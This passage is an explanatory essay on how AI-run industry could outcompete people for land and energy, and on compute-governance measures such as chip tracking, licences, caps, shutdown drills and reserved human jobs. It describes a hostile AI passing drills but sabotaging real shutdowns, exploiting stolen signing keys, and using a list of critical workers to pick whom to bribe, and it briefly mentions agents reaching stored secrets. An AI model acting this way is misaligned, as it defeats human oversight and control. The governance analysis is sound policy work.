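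The neighbour does harm if it wants the same things we do, and physical limits make that likely if growth this fast continues. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If AI-run industry starts with a tenth of that and its energy use grows as fast as its output, it will need 5,000 terawatts after 30 years, roughly what solar panels covering all the land on Earth would produce. Reaching that level would take about ten years longer if AI needed 7% less energy each year for the same output. Without that saving, it would take 11 years if output doubled every year, as in Binder's fastest case.

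Growth would probably slow before then, or shift towards products that need little energy, such as software. AI-run industry might also expand into space. But under exponential growth, one planet can meet the demands of both people and machines for only a few decades.

### Paying more for the field

A hectare of wheat might yield four tonnes, worth about $900. Solar panels on the same hectare might produce 800 megawatt-hours a year, worth $24,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Panels haven't replaced wheat because installing them costs far more than buying seed, and demand for electricity is limited. Robots could make panels cheap, and an industry that could always use more chips would buy nearly any amount of power.

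Suppose solar companies then offer farmers $10,000 a year in rent for each hectare. Four tonnes of wheat contain enough calories for about 16 people, so to keep the field for food, each of them would have to pay an extra $625 a year. Someone who earns $30,000 a year could afford that, but someone who lives on $1,000 could starve, although nobody had taken anything from them. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), markets allocate resources by ability to pay, which is often very unequal, so needing something is not enough to get it. If rents also rose by 30% a year, the extra cost would exceed $30,000 per person after about 15 years, and the person earning $30,000 would starve too.

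People might find cheaper ways to produce food. Greenhouses and food grown in tanks need much less land, and an AI economy would be good at building them. But they need energy, which AI industry would also be bidding for.

### What happened to horses

Working horses are the usual example of a population that lost its economic value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of its cropland. Tractors and lorries then became cheaper than feeding a horse. By 1960 about three million were left, and farmers had turned most of that land over to other uses.

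Tractors replaced horses without attacking them, and AI could likewise outcompete humanity without violence. Several million horses live in the United States today, nearly all kept for sport and companionship, which suggests that a population with no economic value can survive if someone powerful is fond of it.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote, make laws, decide for themselves whether to have children, and can read about what is coming. An AI company that wanted a farmer's field would have to buy it, and the farmer could refuse or ask a very high price. Horses never owned the fields that fed them, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. The number of horses fell largely because farmers stopped replacing old animals.

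The wild animals in the objection Barnett considered may be the better comparison for people who had lost those powers, because those animals never depended on being useful. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth.

Legal rights haven't always been enough for people to keep their land. In 1887, US law began dividing Native American reservations into private plots and opening the rest to settlers. Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. They lost much of the land through sales that were legal at the time, often because they owed taxes or needed money. Most of them couldn't vote for the Congress that wrote the law. Owners who can vote are in a much stronger position, as long as elected governments can enforce their decisions.

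### Could people live on what they own?

At present, all the owners of AI-run companies are people. In a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, Rob Wiblin raised the objection that if people own the AI systems, the profits flow to people, who should end up richer and more powerful than ever.

The arithmetic supports this for people who own enough. If rents rise 30% a year and someone earns 30% on their investments but spends a tenth of the return, their wealth grows 27% a year. After 30 years, their wealth will have fallen by only about half relative to rents, while the wages of a worker whose pay grows 3% a year will have fallen by a factor of about a thousand.

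Wages might do better than that. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the number of tasks that need people falls towards zero, and works out the conditions under which total wages stay above some minimum. Total wages depend on how fast output grows compared with how fast workers' share of it shrinks. If output doubles every two years and workers' share halves over the same period, total wages stay the same. If their share instead halves every year, total wages halve every two years despite the growth in output.

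Most people own very little, so they would need a share of the new wealth before their wages lost their value. Norway shows that this is possible. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and a 4% return would pay every Norwegian about $12,000 a year. Few other countries have a comparable fund.

Companies could give workers shares instead. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies a market in which companies automate more than is good for them collectively, because each keeps all the savings from laying off its own staff but bears only part of the resulting loss in spending. Sharing profits with workers restores some of that spending. With ten companies, if workers spend half of their profit income on those companies' products, the model's formula implies that sharing every dollar of profit removes only about 9% of the excess automation. If they spend nine-tenths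 of it there, sharing removes nearly half. Workers who held shares would still have an income after losing their jobs, which matters more here than whether the companies automated too much.

Ownership protects people only if it also gives them control. Mowshowitz expects many people to set AI systems free to earn and spend money, because an AI that doesn't need its owner's approval can act faster. Some AI systems would then have no real owner. Others would have owners who signed whatever the AI recommended, like the heir to a business who has never read its accounts. Such an heir can live comfortably for decades if the managers are honest and the courts work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that Laine later reworked for The Intelligence Curse, adds that a bigger worry than inequality between people is that human owners as a group could lose their importance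 once factories and data centres can run without them.

### Could governments set land and energy aside?

Governments could also deal with the sixth step directly by reserving what people need and forbidding anyone to buy it. The energy reserve would eventually be a very small share of the total, since all the energy people use today would be 0.4% of what an AI economy the size of the one above would consume. The share of land reserved for farming would be larger, because farmland covers about a third of the world's land, but better farming could shrink that.

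*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company that AI agents would run, relies on politics to prevent human disempowerment. People would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could tax the new companies to support those who lost their jobs. People have these powers under current law, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether they would still work if the companies paid nearly all the taxes, wrote most of the news and supplied the police with their equipment.

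Competition between countries is a more immediate problem. Suppose one country's reserves slow its growth from 30% to 24% a year. After 20 years, its economy will be about two-fifths as large as that of an otherwise identical rival that reserved nothing. That might be acceptable in peacetime, since people in both countries would be vastly richer than today, but a government that feared invasion might decide the reserves were too risky. It would have much less to fear if its rivals had agreed to make the same reserves.

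Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for showing a society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, whereas people in real societies also push back. They join movements, reject products and vote governments out, in response to what they expect as well as what has already happened. The expectation of powerful AI might therefore cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

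This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as automatic. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but their main answer is that growing economic power would influence politics and culture. Jedlička gives less reason to think the opposition would win, and a backlash in one country could push the factories to another.

Whether humanity is outcompeted might depend on timing. Davidad, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, put extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is hard, but thought people could lose control irreversibly within one to five years. If the gap is roughly that long, people would have to reserve their farmland while food was still cheap and most of them still had jobs.

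## How could people keep their hold on compute, and what would it cost?

Most plans for keeping control of compute start with knowing where the chips are. By December 2026 governments had made more progress on this than on any of the other ideas below, mainly because they wanted to stop smuggling. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 of them were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025.

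### Finding the chips

A chip registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it should be. Inspectors could check the list by visiting, but timing a message to the chip and back is cheaper. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it within two milliseconds. The chip then can't be more than 200 kilometres from the computer. A smuggler could make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make the reply arrive sooner.

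IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates this method as the most promising and concludes that software alone could do it fairly cheaply. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the building.

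The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require such a check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose timed messages, audits or signed statements from companies. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster the company could track its chips.

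Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was required agreed on December 3 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

On November 30, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. The company hasn't given a start date either.

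Enforcement may be weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would accept "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for this reason. The agency that would enforce the rules also has very little money and staff, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

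Even perfect enforcement wouldn't show what a chip was doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has had rules against such remote use since November 19. But the Chip Security Act applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it wouldn't help anyone find a hostile AI running in Virginia.

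### Limits built into the chips

Chips could also be designed to run only with a valid digital licence, which a regulator would have to renew before it expired. With 30-day licences, a hostile AI could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator stopped renewing them. One-hour licences would stop it within an hour, but an outage of a few hours at the licensing office would also shut down every hospital system that relied on AI.

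Nobody has made this compulsory. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in 2025, arguing that hackers would exploit them.

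The idea has a larger role in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its proposals are called Plan A. Under these, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Data centres would use cruder switches until that technology is ready.

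Nvidia's worry about hackers applies even more to a hostile AI. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep their own chips running and switch off everybody else's. OpenAI's agents gained access to stored secrets in July, though they weren't built for espionage. Existing chips would also lack the feature. If the number of chips in use doubled each year and every new chip had the feature, one chip in eight would still lack it after three years.

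### International caps

A cap would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would set such limits, track chips, and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

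Suppose the limit is 10^24 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10^14 a second would need about 80 years to reach it, so 1,000 of them would need about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to check a site with 1,000 chips about once a month, and one with 10,000 every three days, to see what the chips had been running.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give the job to an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Countries couldn't import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their AI rules. This gives most countries a strong reason to join, but the threat is weakest against China, which has its own chip industry and is one of the countries whose participation matters most. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls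 on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

Before agreeing on whether to halt AI development, governments could build the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world stop it on demand. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) call this an "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They list about 400 research questions for this and other approaches, which gives some idea of how much work remains. No international cap on compute was in force in December 2026.

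### Shutdown drills

Governments could require data centres to prove regularly that they can shut down, including their backup generators. California's kill-switch order of September 2026 comes closest to this requirement.

Electricity companies already have similar arrangements with large customers. Hydro-Québec can tell cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to reduce their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency.

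One successful shutdown drill is weak evidence that a site can shut down reliably. Even after 12 passes in a row, the site's true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 60 passes to bring that limit down to about 5%. The drills would be cheap by the industry's standards. Shutting down 100,000 chips for an hour each month would cost $3.6 million a year at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, while the chips themselves cost about $4 billion at Astral Codex Ten's price of $40,000 each.

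Drills would probably have exposed a fault like the one in September, when OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work. They are much worse at revealing sabotage, because a hostile AI could let every drill succeed and interfere only with the real shutdown. The testers would therefore need to include people, or other AI systems, trying hard to defeat the switch.

### Grid connections

Utilities and energy regulators decide which large sites can connect to the grid, and on what terms. They could ask an applicant whether it will train advanced models, who its customers are and which of its services hospitals or banks rely on. They could then refuse to connect a site that had no working shutdown procedure.

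Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. Singapore makes developers compete for a fixed amount of data-centre capacity, and Ireland requires new data centres to add generating capacity of their own. Governments have mostly used these powers to protect their grids and climate targets, but the same officials could enforce safety conditions.

The Texas pause also shows the limits of the method. A pause on approvals delays new sites but doesn't switch off any that are already connected. A developer can avoid it by building in another state or installing gas turbines next to the data centre. Ireland's rule may even make AI harder to control, because a data centre with its own power station is much harder for the grid operator to cut off.

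### Keeping some jobs for people

Governments could reserve some jobs in chip and power production for people, such as repairing lithography machines or running power-station control rooms. The United States already requires licensed operators at the controls of nuclear reactors. The Match Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Washington evidently thinks that controlling the visits of a few technicians gives it some leverage. But as of December 2026, no government had reserved jobs for people in order to keep leverage over AI.

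Such a rule is hard to design so that it still works in a takeover. Suppose the law requires a person to press a button before each batch of chips leaves the factory. If a machine could press it too, an AI that had seized the factory would ignore the law. People keep leverage only if no machine can do the job, so governments would have to stop companies from building robots that can do it and from training AI systems on what the workers know. Companies would have a strong incentive to cheat, and a country that allowed the robots might produce chips faster than its rivals.

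### Getting rid of the chips

AI researcher David Krueger would go much further. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* (April 2026), he argues that governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He points out that the supply chain is very concentrated. For example, ASML's machines depend on lenses from the German company Zeiss, and most of the raw material for chips comes from one mining district in North Carolina. All the main parts of the chain are in the United States or places friendly to it.

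Krueger suggests that governments compensate the companies, buy back stray chips at a generous price, and sign a treaty that lets countries check on one another. They might also have to watch former chip specialists to make sure none secretly resumed their work. He expects consumers to give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in the past decade. A reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC, which also makes the chips for many of those phones and laptops. The post leaves this unclear, and the cost depends heavily on the answer.

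Closing chip factories without collecting existing chips would reduce compute slowly, because those chips would last for years. Hidden chips would also give a country a larger advantage once others had given theirs up. A country with 100,000 secret chips would gain little while its rivals ran millions under inspection, but it might gain a decisive advantage if they had none.

### The same model from fewer chips

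All these measures work best while a dangerous model needs many chips. Better algorithms keep reducing that number. The table shows how it would change for a capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today.

| Requirements fall each year by a factor of | Chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Power needed after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5,600 | 1,700 | 530 | 1,200 kW |
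| 3 | 3,300 | 370 | 41 | 260 kW |
| 6 | 1,700 | 46 | 1 or 2 | 32 kW |

At $40,000 each, the original 10,000 chips cost $400 million. After three years at the threefold rate, 370 chips would cost about $15 million, and at the sixfold rate 46 would cost under $2 million. A small company could afford 46 chips and power them from an ordinary commercial electricity supply. To keep the same capability out of reach for three years at the threefold rate, governments would also have to lower a cap of 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22.

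Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Some later estimates are about sixfold a year or more. These figures tend to combine the effects of better algorithms and better training data. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones, so someone with 46 chips might benefit less than the table suggests.

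Secrecy could slow this process, since a hidden project can only use methods it knows about. But Plan A would make developers publish the research behind their models, to stop a few companies from monopolising AI, and anyone with unregistered chips could read that research too.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone using an open-weight model can skip training, because somebody else has already paid for it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. Astral Codex Ten expected in 2026 that they would take another six to 12 months to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos, which are among the most worrying models. The lag depends heavily on which tests people use, but on either estimate governments would have little time to act after seeing a dangerous capability in a closed model.

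Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but wouldn't try to recover older ones from people's computers. The ban would need China's help, since most open-weight models are Chinese. Astral Codex Ten adds that companies may stop releasing such models anyway. The latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion.

### Chips outside the registry

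The chips smuggled into China would be enough for 45 training runs of 10,000 chips each, if their owners could bring them together. Scattered chips are much less useful for training, which requires chips to exchange data constantly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could arrange in secret.

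That margin would shrink too. If requirements fell threefold a year, the same model would take about 0.2% to 0.4% of today's devices after three years. A large botnet (a network of hijacked computers) might supply some of those devices.

How much this matters depends on whether an AI capability is still dangerous three years after it first appears. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that an AI trained in giant data centres would be so far ahead that nothing trained at home could challenge it. If the danger is that one AI overpowers the others, whoever controls the largest data centres keeps the advantage. But if the danger is a model that can help design a pandemic pathogen, better models elsewhere reduce the danger only if they can stop the disease.

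### Who would hold the switch?

Whoever can switch off the world's AI chips can also decide who may use them. Once businesses, newspapers and armies rely on AI, a government with that power could ruin an opposition party or a neighbouring country without using military force. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a small group that controls what AI needs can stay prosperous while everybody else loses out.

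Critics of strict compute control think it could create a permanent dictatorship, and that this could be worse than the dangers the controls were meant to prevent. They especially worry about giving governments such power while democracy is weakening in many countries. Supporters acknowledge some of this risk. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate the risk that it would lock in something like a global authoritarian regime as medium. They also rate this risk as medium under today's light regulation, and as high under an American government project that raced to dominate AI.

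Krueger argues that delaying controls on compute would make them harsher. If dangerous AI becomes cheap enough to build almost anywhere, governments may drift into mass surveillance to find it. If a disaster takes them by surprise, they may bomb data centres. On this view, closing a few factories now would threaten freedom less than searching millions of computers later.

### Sharing the switch

Plan A's answer to the risk of dictatorship is to give the switch to two rival governments. The details matter, because a rule that makes it easy to stop AI also makes the switch easy to abuse. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of refusing a halt that the world needs, and a 2% chance each year of ordering one for selfish reasons. If the two decide independently, the results are:

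| Rule | Chance that a needed halt fails | Chance of a selfish halt each year |
|---|---|---|
| Either government can halt AI | 1% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

Plan A chooses the rule in the top row, which makes sense if a failed halt could mean extinction. But two governments might work together against their own citizens. The plan therefore gives the US Congress a role, makes large training projects public and offers other countries a share of compute for joining. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten, which broadly supports the plan, warns that a government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and drop the ones that spread it.

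### Regulating factories instead of people

Supporters also say the rules can stay narrow. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and the number of large data centres is limited, so officials could inspect those sites and leave ordinary users alone. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published by From the New World, argues that limits on hardware intrude less on constitutional rights than limits on software or published research.

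Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government, secure their stocks and submit to inspections. These rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't turned the United States into a police state. The US government also imposed demanding chip rules in January 2026, including customer checks and outside testing, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed.

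Readers replied that computers are harder to separate than medicines, because an AI chip is an optimised version of something that billions of people own. If the law set a threshold, chipmakers would design products just below it, and regulators would respond by widening the rules. Plan A partly concedes the point. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates, production would approach that level in the mid-2030s, so the narrow version of the rules may last only about a decade.

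### Is a chip like uranium?

Nuclear controls are the usual precedent for international inspection. The IAEA has inspected reactors and enrichment plants for decades without a world government. Advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because only ASML sells the machines needed to make them, while several countries have learnt to enrich uranium themselves.

AI chips are harder to monitor than uranium. Large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, electricity and bombs, so inspectors can watch the reactor and ignore everyone who uses the power. AI chips can be used for medical research, films, weapons design and private conversations, and an inspector can't tell which without looking at somebody's work. Researchers have looked for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, but they haven't yet found a complete solution.

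Nuclear controls also failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb. One more nuclear-armed state was bad but survivable. If a single uncontrolled AI project could be catastrophic, AI controls would have to work better than nuclear ones, which would probably require more intrusive inspections.

### Measuring how much AI depends on people

Governments can't judge whether these costs are worthwhile without knowing how much leverage people still have. An agency could draw up the map of the supply chain that Cotra wants, recording for each step:

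- how much output the step would keep if its workers left and machines did what they could
- how long it would run before it stopped
- how long stocks would last after that
- how long it would take to train new workers or install robots.

An average across steps would be misleading. Suppose a chain has ten steps that all have to work, and without people nine would keep 90% of their output and the tenth would keep 5%. The average is 81.5%, but the whole chain could produce at most 5%, so AI would still depend heavily on people. From the figures for each step, the agency would know which workers mattered most. It would also know how suddenly AI's dependence on people could fall, because a robot that could do the tenth step could raise the chain's output without people from 5% to as much as 90%.

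The agency should record time as well as output, because a halt in chip production would take much longer to have an effect than a power cut. Strikes, storms and epidemics show how long some sites can run with few staff, and companies' repair records show how often machines have fixed faults that no engineer had planned for. Deliberate lockouts could provide the missing data, starting with single machines.

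In Mohseni's terms, the first measurement estimates independence, θ. If θ rose from 0.3 to 0.5 in two years, governments would have some warning that strikes were becoming less effective. They would also need to track the AI's bargaining power.

Companies might exaggerate their automation to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, so inspectors would have to measure some of it themselves. They should probably publish only the totals. A complete list of the people and sites that AI can't do without would help governments protect them, but a hostile AI could also use it to decide whom to bribe and which skills to learn first.
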